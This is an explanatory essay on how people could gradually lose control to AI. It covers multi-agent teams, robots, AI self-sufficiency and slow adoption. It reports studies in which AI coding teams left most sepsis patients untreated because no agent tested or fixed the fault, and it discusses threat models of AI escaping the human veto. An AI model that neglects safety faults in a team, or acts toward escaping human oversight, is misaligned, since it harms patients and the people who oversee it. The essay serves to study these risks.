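In November 2026, AI companies' leaders argued in public about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligence. The Axios article *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would do this, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,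 publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its report.

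The distinction between completing a task and governing works well for cars. A driverless car makes decisions that people's lives depend on, but the passenger chooses the destination and voters can change the traffic laws. The distinction is harder to apply to a central bank. Elected governments already leave the task of keeping inflation near 2% to experts, but an AI that set interest rates would also have to decide how many people should lose their jobs to bring inflation down a year sooner. Unless a legislature had settled that in advance, the AI would be doing some governing as part of its task.

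One reason to hand over such decisions, besides saving effort, is that AI might make them better. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence's beliefs would be more likely to be true than ours on most topics, so we should defer to it whenever feasible. Suppose an AI shares a health minister's goals and its plan would save 1,000 more lives a year than hers. If she insists on her own plan because she wants to be the one who decides, 1,000 more people will die each year.

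This argument is strong if the AI's judgment is better and its goals are the right ones. Both are hard to establish for the decisions that matter most, because feedback is slow and people disagree about the goals. Some people would also want to govern themselves even if they did it somewhat worse, much as most adults wouldn't let a wiser relative choose their career.

The minister could try to get most of the benefit by taking the AI's advice while keeping the right to refuse it. This gives her time to learn where the AI can be trusted and lets her reject its advice if it is wrong. But the better the advice is, the less reason she has to refuse it. People could therefore lose influence faster to an AI with very good judgment than to one with mediocre judgment, even if nobody makes a mistake.

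In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic treats giving AI power that people could not take back as a separate and much more serious step, and says it wants to avoid such choices for now wherever possible. A government could apply the same idea by letting an AI control hospital budgets for five years, after which its authority would lapse unless parliament renewed it. The time limit would protect people only if the health ministry still had staff who could write a budget when the five years ended.

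## What many AI systems can do together that one cannot

Several AI systems could together take over a hospital's budget even if none of them could do it alone. One might forecast admissions, another negotiate with drug suppliers and a third check the accounts, while ordinary software passes figures between them. Human organizations work the same way, since no single person at an airline can fly the planes, repair the engines and set the fares. The ability that matters for a gradual loss of control may therefore belong to a whole system of models, tools and firms, and a test of one model could miss it.

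In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that researchers usually pictured superintelligence as a single mind pursuing goals. He proposed thinking of AI as a set of services that perform tasks. New services could then automate human work step by step, and eventually quite thoroughly, even if each did only its own part. Since then, however, companies have mostly given copies of one general model different instructions instead of training a separate system for each task. This makes specialists cheap to produce, but they share many weaknesses.

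Tomašev and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it but have complementary skills. The agents could form something like a company, or trade with each other as people do in financial markets, where prices combine what thousands of traders know. Narrow specialists may also be cheaper than one very capable model for some tasks.

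*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that checking every agent is not the same as checking the system. Suppose the hospital's forecaster slightly underestimates winter admissions, and its scheduler keeps no spare nurses because the forecasts are usually close. Each might pass its own tests, but together they leave the wards short of staff every January.

### How a group gains abilities

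A hospital that needs 50 more accountants has to find and train them. If one AI agent can do the job, the hospital can run 50 copies that afternoon, as long as it can pay for the computing. Copies can also make repeated attempts at the same problem. An agent that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. This helps only if something can identify the attempt that worked, which a computer can do for mathematical proofs but not for merger plans.

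Copies can also divide a job. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of Claude agents had rewritten in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, using about 6 billion tokens. At an illustrative 100 tokens per second, one agent would have needed nearly two years just to generate that many tokens, while 63 agents could do it in 11 days. Working in parallel made the team faster without requiring any agent to be more capable.

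Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the agents also checked each other. Before work began on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true as written, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another's planned argument rested on a false claim, and the second agent dropped the plan.

A second opinion is most useful when the checker makes different mistakes from the system it checks. Suppose an agent gets one drug order in ten wrong. A checker that catches 90% of those errors leaves one wrong order in 100. A copy of the same model may misread the same handwriting. If it catches only half of the errors, one order in 20 is still wrong.

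Finally, a team needs a shared memory. Anthropic's first attempts at the Fermat proof failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that Chen, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prove2Me*. The platform keeps a map of which theorems depend on which, so any agent can see what is ready to prove. It also keeps a searchable description of each theorem, so agents can find and reuse earlier results.

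### How much people directed the two big proofs

People wrote none of the mathematics in the Fermat project and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who started it, occasionally set priorities, such as asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. But the agents followed a published human proof and adapted 106 files from earlier projects. The Next Web reported that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The agents translated known arguments, a job so large that people had expected it to take years.

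In November, Peng and four colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, and described it in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). One agent led the other 999, and they shared their work through an ordinary database. They finished in 28.7 hours with a third as many tokens and no researcher steering them. At Fable 5.2's public price, writing the roughly 2 billion tokens would cost about $80,000, not counting the cost of reading. But the agents started with 47 lemmas already proved in the first project and a list of 60 statements to prove, so some of the planning a manager would otherwise have to do was already done.

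The company Axiom Math used much more human direction. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. The formalization has 43.1 million lines, and the work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, along with many small errors. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors and includes the blueprint that the agents received at the start.

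Neither company reports trying a single agent for comparison. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, says the Fermat proof was too large and interconnected for one agent. But the failed attempts it cites were by teams without the shared map. This shows that a team needs good organization, but leaves open whether one agent could have succeeded with the same map and two years to work.

Formal mathematics also suits teams unusually well. The work splits into thousands of pieces, and the proof checker Lean rejects any piece with a gap in its logic, so one agent can't pass such an error to the others. A finance ministry has no equivalent check. If one agent overestimates next year's tax revenue, the agents that plan hospitals and schools may all build on its figure.

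### When a team does worse than one agent

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They tested 260 configurations and gave each the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

Teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On planning tasks in a game, where each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Errors spread much further when agents worked independently (an error amplification of 17.2) than when a coordinator checked their results (4.4).

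Fixing the total amount of computing makes this a fair test of organization, but it puts teams at a disadvantage because each member gets only part of the computing that a single agent would have. A company with a large budget could give every member as much as the single agent had. The researchers' statistical model also leaves most of the variation in performance unexplained, accounting for only about 37% of it.

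One drawback of a larger team is the extra communication. Eight agents form 28 pairs that might need to talk, and 1,000 agents form 499,500. In tests on building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the applications. Agents can avoid most of the conversations by using a hierarchy or a shared database, which is probably how 1,000 agents could work on one proof.

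More agents also can't speed up steps that have to happen in order. If a tenth of a project must happen one step at a time, even a thousand agents will finish it less than ten times as fast as one. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that produced a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, for $20,000. A UT Austin lecture on the project warns that giving every agent the task "fix the compiler" doesn't divide the work, because they all meet the same bug, edit the same code and undo each other's changes.

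Agents that think alike can also crowd the same option. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) studied agents that had to choose where to send their jobs. In one condition, where the agents could see a record of an earlier success, they all chose the same option in each of 24 runs and left capacity elsewhere unused. Human drivers who hear about the same shortcut can crowd it too, but they differ in how much they trust the tip. If most hospitals ran copies of one purchasing agent, a rumor of a shortage could send them all to the same supplier on the same morning.

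### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

A team can do its work competently and still make choices that a single agent would not. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set two goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient. The goals were incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and even treating only 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445.

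The study compared software built by one agent with software built by a team, in which a manager divided the job among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for two weaker models.

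Better models don't always make worse teams. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation. Teams again did worse on safety, by 3 to 17 points, but Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on another task, therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team of its copies will behave.

In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem if they did notice. These three behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap between the two. For example, a coder who had finished the data-loading module might see that patients would die but treat the problem as somebody else's job. This explanation fits the news recommender less well. The researchers also relied on another Claude model to label the behavior.

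Making agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some teams. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. A similar arrangement, with an independent ethics lead, improved proposals by teams of AI consultants. These remedies take little effort, but somebody has to know that the team needs them. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models might behave differently.

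### One agent for each person

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work together efficiently when they can use each other like tools, with clear requests and results, but struggle when they meet as peers with different goals and no hierarchy. AI representatives that each serve a different person are peers of this kind, unlike the coders, who had the same instructions.

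In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested such representatives in 77 scenarios where people shared something scarce. Either one agent served everyone, or each person had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5. The clinic row shows the share of cases in which both an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who made way got a new one. The other two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible.

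| What people shared | One agent for everybody | One agent per person | One agent per person, with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for everybody in groups of 4 and 8 |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

In a fourth setting, group orders and bookings, a single agent honored one person's special request about twice as often as separate agents did. The message with the request was nearly always sent, but the agent placing the order often did so before reading it. When the researchers reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honored the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the rule.

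The remedies differed by setting. Adding a leader that ranked jobs by value helped with the computing budget. Without a leader, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from 4 to 16 people. At the clinic, it was enough to tell agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. The single agent was not given these instructions, so the comparison favors the improved team.

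These results bear on Greenblatt and Duvenaud's disagreement about whether loyal AI representatives would let people keep control. The representatives often wasted what their users shared, even though the conflicts were mild and sensible compromises existed. But a rule or a leader could fix most of these failures, which is more encouraging than if the agents had been unable to cooperate at all. Rival governments would find such fixes harder, because they would first have to agree on who writes the rules.

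Poor coordination also gives people a reason to hand a shared decision to one AI. If 16 researchers lose half of their computing budget because their AI agents coordinate poorly, they may gladly let a single agent divide it. They will get more done, but each will have less say over whose work comes first.

### What tests of single models miss

METR's longest time horizon for a single model is 27 hours, but a team of agents finished a formalization that people had expected to take years. Tests of single models therefore understate what AI can do when a job divides into parts and a computer can check each one. Much software work and some accounting can be divided and checked this way. In such work, models that look too weak to replace a department might replace most of it once a company organizes them well.

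The same tests probably overstate how well AI would run the department as a whole. An agent that notices a deadly fault when working alone may ignore it when it is one of nine agents. Good scores for single agents can't show whether any agent in a team will check the final result, and most of a government's results are much harder to check than a list of missed sepsis cases.

However, most people can lose influence over a system while a few still help run it. A company might replace 2,000 employees with AI agents but keep 20 managers to set priorities and step in when the agents lose track, as Peng did. Those managers could still change course. For this early stage of gradual disempowerment, tests of single models are more likely to overestimate the capability required than to underestimate it. An economy like Critch's production web, which runs without such managers, would need groups of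 agents that find and repair their own failures across many firms. Neither the proofs nor the 2026 experiments come close to showing that agents can do this.

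## Whether robots are needed

Critch's production web needs both robots and well-organized software, because companies that run without people have to mine their own copper and repair their own power lines. A slow loss of control might not require companies to run entirely without people. Robots could be necessary for replacing most human labor, taking away people's political influence, or making the loss permanent, and they may matter more for one of these than the others.

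### Replacing most labor

AI without a body can do only work that a person could do through a computer. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, the two economists consider this an upper limit. These jobs pay better than average and account for 46% of all wages. Even if AI took all of them, most American workers would still have work to do in person. Jobs that can be done from home make up a smaller share of employment in poorer countries.

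In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett looked at tasks instead of whole jobs. He had GPT-4o label every task in a US government database of occupations as remote or not. About 34% of the tasks were remote, but only 13% of occupations had top five tasks that were all remote.

How much the remaining physical work protects people depends on whether extra computer work can take its place. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Barnett's formula for total output is Y = [0.34R^ρ + 0.66N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where R and N are the amounts of remote and in-person work compared with today, and ρ = 1 − 1/σ. He assumes that half of the displaced remote workers move to in-person jobs, which raises N to about 1.26. With 100 times as much remote work, the formula gives these results:

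| | Today | σ = 0.5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1 | 1.9 | 31 |
| Share of income from in-person work | 66% | 99% | 4% |

If σ is low, output can't double, and nearly all income goes to in-person workers such as nurses and builders. If σ is high, these workers receive a tiny share of the income in a huge economy, even though robots haven't replaced any of them.

Barnett thinks the high value is more likely. His main evidence is that US output fell by only about 9% between late 2019 and mid-2020, although roughly a third of workers had started working from home. But farm workers, truck drivers and nurses kept going to work. The pandemic mostly tested whether office workers could do their usual jobs at home, and more office work probably couldn't have replaced farm work. Barnett acknowledges that many of the tasks that moved home may already have been possible to do remotely.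 Dingel and Neiman warned in a column for CEPR, a network of economists, that jobs people can do at home probably depend heavily on those they can't.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use the low value of 0.5 for substitution between tasks and assume no rapid progress in robotics. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive jobs and 34% higher in all other jobs than they would have been without AI. Labor's share of income still falls from 60% to 45%, as more income goes to the owners of capital.

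The scenario shows how AI could seriously weaken office workers' bargaining power while electricians gained some, though it is not a forecast. AI therefore needs robots to replace most workers, but it could compete for nearly half of American wages without them. The jobs it could compete for without robots include many in management, law and administration, and people in those jobs have more say than most in how companies and governments are run.

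### AI that directs human hands

AI could also do physical work by telling people what to do. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss workers who wear head-mounted cameras and follow an AI's instructions through earpieces. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and other robots, thinks AI could in theory run a whole society this way at least a decade before robots could affordably do everything people do. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

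They might put up with a milder version for good pay. Delivery drivers already follow routes chosen by an app, and some warehouse workers take spoken instructions from software through a headset. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described a three-stage "industrial explosion" that begins with AI-directed human labor. They argued that this first stage could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Workers would be in great demand, so they could earn high wages and still have no say in what they built.

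Instructions from AI could also make strikes less effective. Suppose 500 electricians walk out of a power company. Today the company can't replace them quickly, because an apprenticeship takes about four years. If an AI can watch through a camera and talk a newcomer through each repair, the company might have a new crew in a month. It would still need 500 people, but they could be almost anyone, so the electricians would lose most of their bargaining power even without robots.

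This works only if instructions can replace skill. Someone who has never used a chisel won't carve a good joint just by following spoken instructions, and a mistake with a live cable can kill. A strike would also still succeed if everyone who could do the work joined it, not just the trained electricians, but a whole city is much harder to organize than a single trade.

### Soldiers and police who can refuse

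Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, and a government that wants to stop a protest by force needs people willing to use it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government can't do too much harm to the groups its soldiers and police come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Units and individual officers can also refuse particular orders.

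Refusal works only if enough people refuse. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army removed him, and other commanders led his troops into the city.

Surveillance software could weaken this check by reducing the number of people a government needs. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, or roughly one for every 180 people in the country, as well as a large network of informants. A far smaller staff could do much of that work using software that transcribes calls and summarizes messages.

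Suppose a government needs 50,000 police to control its capital during mass protests, but only 5,000 of them would fire on a crowd. If software helps the government find and arrest the organizers before a crowd forms, 5,000 may be enough. The government can pick the most loyal officers, and it never has to give the order that the other 45,000 would refuse. Planning software could also split an operation into tasks that seem harmless. An officer who blocks a road may not know that one colleague is cutting off phone service and another is driving prisoners away.

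A smaller force is also easier to overwhelm. If the software misses one march, 5,000 officers may face half the city. The government depends more on each officer, who could demand a great deal in return for loyalty. The Stasi's surveillance did not save the East German government. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces did not fire on them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to let states predict and shut down unrest much more effectively than this. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about future systems, and even with better surveillance, a government would still have to work out what to do when most of the country turns against it at once.

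Machines that use force could change that, and they don't need a plumber's physical skills. An armed drone can kill someone without being able to climb stairs or change a tire, so governments may be able to automate part of their armies long before they can automate construction or nursing. Drones are much less useful for guarding prisoners, searching apartments or making people go to work, so a government that relied on them might survive an uprising and still be unable to run the country.

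People can also lose political influence without anyone using force, for example if ministers follow AI advice so regularly that elections change little. This doesn't require robots, which matter more if people notice and try to take their influence back.

### AI that could keep itself running

As long as AI depends on people's physical labor, people have a veto, because AI will stop running if enough of them stop working. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes the point at which people would lose that veto, when a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without them. These systems would have to run their own power plants, repair their own machines, mine quartz and turn it into chips.

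*Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 essay, gives a much simpler picture of an economy without people. A company that uses mining robots to produce steel trades with a company that uses steel to make mining robots. The two could keep expanding even if no human wanted either product. The essay leaves open whether a real economy, which is vastly more complicated, could form such a loop.

Cotra told Lee that self-sufficient AI would more likely than not arrive within 10 years. Lee put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

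They also disagreed about how many people AI would need shortly before that point. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, but thinks millions of robots might one day need only thousands. Lee expects the number to stay much higher because the remaining jobs will be scattered around the world. Even if a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the rest. The number matters because it is far easier to bribe or threaten a few thousand people than tens of millions.

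Workers also know things that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge, because making more chips is so profitable. She also expects future AI to be better at working things out by trial and error.

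### Robots in 2026

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. Its *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) reports that companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics.

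These robots mostly do a narrow range of jobs in places designed for them. Humanoid robots, which could in principle take over jobs designed for people, are much rarer. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports the federation's first count of humanoid sales, which covers industrial and professional use but not consumer or military models. Many of the 7,000 went to research institutions or to companies that used them to collect training data. Carmakers, among the first to try them, had at most a few dozen in each plant.

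This is better evidence of what humanoids can do than their running and boxing in China's robot games. A carmaker with thousands of workers would presumably buy more than a few dozen humanoids if the machines already saved money. Bank of America's researchers expect 1.2 million shipments by 2030, but few companies have found a use for humanoids.

Researchers disagree about whether humanoids mainly lack good brains or good bodies. Cotra leans toward brains. Binder (2026) agrees in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, noting that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. Amputees can farm and weld with a prosthesis made of two rigid fingers. Lee thinks today's robot hands are far worse than human ones at tasks such as picking something up without crushing it, and that the machines break too easily.

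Better AI could quickly make existing robots much more useful if AI is what limits them, but if their bodies are the problem, companies have to design and build better machines first. Remote control can help tell which it is, because if a skilled person can do a job through a robot, the robot's body is good enough for that job. But as Binder says, companies have used remote control only where a person couldn't be present, which suggests that a robot whose body can do a job may still be too slow or expensive to compete.

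Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labor costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Lee worries about repairs, which could cost more than the robot saves. If the robot saves about $5,000 a week but needs a $6,000 replacement for a worn-out elbow motor every week, it will never pay for itself, however good its software is.

### How fast robots could multiply

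Robots could quickly become common if they could build more robots. In Davidson and Hadshar's second stage, robot factories replace human physical labor and could double in number about once a year with today's physical technology. In the third stage, tiny machines that build on a very small scale might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient through new, biologically inspired technology instead of ordinary robots.

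Binder reached a similar figure for the robot stage by a different method. He used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it reinvested its output. It would double in size about every year, or in well under two years if construction took time. If it reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months.

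Today's economy can't expand just by building factories, because new factories need new workers. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make robots to do the work, more of the output could go into expansion.

The change would take longer starting from today's economy. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. He also expects robot production to rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. That is far above the federation's forecast for 2029, but the federation is forecasting ordinary demand for factory robots, while Binder assumes AI that can already do all human cognitive work. Today's slow growth in robot numbers is therefore weak evidence against him. The weaker part of his case is the assumption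 that such AI could also operate robots well and cheaply enough for nearly every physical job.

Binder argues that a few jobs that only people can do wouldn't stop the expansion, since the economy could still grow 20-fold if people had to do one task in 20. Explosive growth can therefore begin well before an economy can do without people, and the workers it still needs could halt production by refusing to work.

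### What could keep people from using their veto

Two British coal strikes show how much a veto depends on preparation. In early 1974, a miners' strike led the prime minister, Edward Heath, to call an election, which he lost. By the time the miners went on strike again in 1984, Margaret Thatcher's government had stockpiled large amounts of coal at power stations. Many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working, and the strike collapsed after a year, even though Britain still needed coal and no machine had replaced the miners.

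An economy run by AI could prepare in similar ways. Existing chips might last for years, so a strike at the chip factories would take a long time to affect the AI already in use. A strike at the power stations could stop that AI within days, but it would also cut power to hospitals, water pumps and refrigerators. Losing the AI would also badly harm people who depend on it for their food.

Workers would also have to agree to act together. A miner in Chile, a technician in Taiwan and a lineman in Texas might all be unhappy with how much AI controls, but each could lose a good wage by walking out alone. New workers directed by AI might replace some of them, and surveillance could expose anyone who tried to organize the rest. Many might not want to strike if they were comfortable and saw no single decision worth objecting to.

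Even without robots, people's loss of influence could last as long as these obstacles to resistance did. North Korea's government has held on for more than 75 years despite needing its people's labor. But such a government has to keep preventing resistance, and one successful general strike could end its power. Once AI could maintain and defend itself without people, a general strike would no longer threaten it.

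## How far use of AI lags behind what it can do

Software and robots displace people only after an organization puts them to work. In early 2026, only 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI at all, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Yet by February, the best model matched or beat professionals in about three-quarters of OpenAI's GDPval comparisons.

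One of these figures counts businesses and the other counts tasks, so the difference between them is meaningless. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, Anthropic, 2026) makes a fairer comparison. Language models could in theory do or speed up about 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but people were using Claude for only about 33% of them. The true gap is smaller, since people also use other companies' models.

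### Any use, regular use and rebuilt work

Survey estimates of AI use vary widely depending on who is surveyed and what is counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms were weighted by their number of employees. For example, if a town has 99 shops with ten employees each and one bank with 1,000, and only the bank uses AI, then 1% of the town's firms use AI, but that 1% employs about half of the town's workers.

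Estimates of AI use also depend on how surveys word the question. The Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, but since November 2025 it has asked whether they use it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot now counts as a user, though it might have answered no before.

Workers report more use than firms do. In November 2025, about 41% of American workers said they used generative AI for work (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Many of them work for large firms, and some probably use a chatbot without their employer knowing. Official Canadian data show a similar figure of 35.9% for the year before March 2026, ranging from 65.6% in professional and technical services to 16.3% in hotels and restaurants (Liang 2026, *How AI is changing the workplace*). The Canadian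 figure can include workers who tried a chatbot only once that year.

Reported AI use is much higher among French firms than American ones, but the surveys measure it differently. Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France in early 2026 and found that 67% used generative AI, though most of those were experimenting or using it only a little. The survey left out firms with fewer than 20 employees. The US Census question covers only the previous two weeks. By August, the share of American firms using AI ranged from about a fifth among the smallest to more than a third among the largest, according to Census figures collected in Poleg's *Data Dashboard*.

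None of these rates measures how many firms have rebuilt their work around AI. An accounting firm where one partner asks a chatbot to polish her emails counts the same as one where AI agents close the books every month, although only the second has changed who does the work.

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks what people do with Claude. The newest edition (Anthropic, June 2026) reports conversations separately from use through the company's programming interface, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. An earlier edition found that AI was spreading faster than 20th-century technologies had, but that its use was still concentrated in a few regions and a few of the tasks that firms do. Usage records can't show what happened to the work afterwards, so in April 2026 Anthropic also began surveying users.

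### Why organizations are slow

A mortgage lender might take 30 days to handle an application, though its staff spend only five hours on it. The rest is time spent waiting for an appraiser, an employer's letter or a free hour with the underwriter. If AI takes over four of the five hours, the lender saves some wages but the customer still waits about 30 days. To gain more, the lender has to reorganize the work, for instance by ordering the appraisal on the first day and having AI chase missing documents overnight. Managers whose departments would shrink have little reason to speed up this change.

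The AI also needs data and access. The lender may keep applications in one system and payments in another, while only one long-serving employee remembers the reasons for past exceptions. Someone has to bring all this together and decide what the AI may read or change. The French survey suggests that this matters a lot. Predictive AI often needs well-organized data and closer integration, and only about a third of firms used it, half as many as used chatbots and other generative tools.

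American lenders have to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and they remain responsible if software discriminates, so their lawyers will want to know how the AI reaches its decisions before it makes any. Lenders also need people who understand both mortgages and AI, and small firms often have none. A lender may not trust the system until it has run alongside the staff for six months, which means paying for both. During that time, staff who expect to lose their jobs may be reluctant to point out what the AI has missed.

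If the lender spends four months on data, three on legal review, six on the trial and three on training, it needs 16 months even if nothing goes wrong. But some of that apparent lag in adoption comes from the AI's limited capability. The trial is long because errors are hard to spot, and a more reliable model would shorten it.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

Factory electrification, Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for slow adoption, shows what kind of reorganizing takes so long. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to each machine, so the machines had to stand near the shaft. As Paul David explains in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the big gains came once each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-story buildings.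 But owners had little reason to tear down old factories that were still sound. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and about half of it 20 years later.

AI could spread faster than electric motors did because it runs on computers that firms already have, and employees can learn to use it by talking to it. It could also do some of the work of reorganizing a firm around it. But AI may need access to confidential files, unlike a motor, and its failures are harder to notice. A firm may also put off reorganizing around this year's model because next year's might need a different arrangement.

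Reorganizing can make a firm look less productive at first. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) is named for the shape this produces on a graph, where measured productivity dips and then climbs. Suppose 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year, and ten of them then spend a year preparing data and redesigning jobs. Output falls to $9 million, and measured productivity falls by 10%, because the statistics count the ten employees' hours but not the better-organized company they are building. When output later rises to $12 million, the statistics show a large gain but leave out the year of work that made it possible.

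For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. The French firms also reported limited effects, mostly productivity gains, and expected more within three years, including a moderate fall in employment.

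The J-curve can explain disappointing figures like these, but so can the simpler idea that AI isn't yet very useful to most firms. If firms are in the early part of the curve, they should be spending heavily on retraining and new ways of working, and the first to do so should soon outperform the rest. The French results fit this poorly, since most firms there were still experimenting.

### Are young workers losing jobs to AI?

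Job losses from AI should appear first in "AI-exposed" occupations, those whose tasks AI can do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such losses in payroll records from the company ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They found no widespread losses, except among workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6% overall.

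The French study *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) combines administrative records of permanent hires and departures with a survey of firms' AI use. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives its main figures. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports the results of a Statistics Canada study based on the country's labor force survey.

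| Change since late 2022 | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| United States: employment, ages 22–25 | down 11% | up 10% |
| France: permanent hires, ages 21–29 | down 28% | down 7.5% |
| Canada: hiring rate, ages 15–29 | from 3.2% to 3.0% | from 4.0% to 3.3% |

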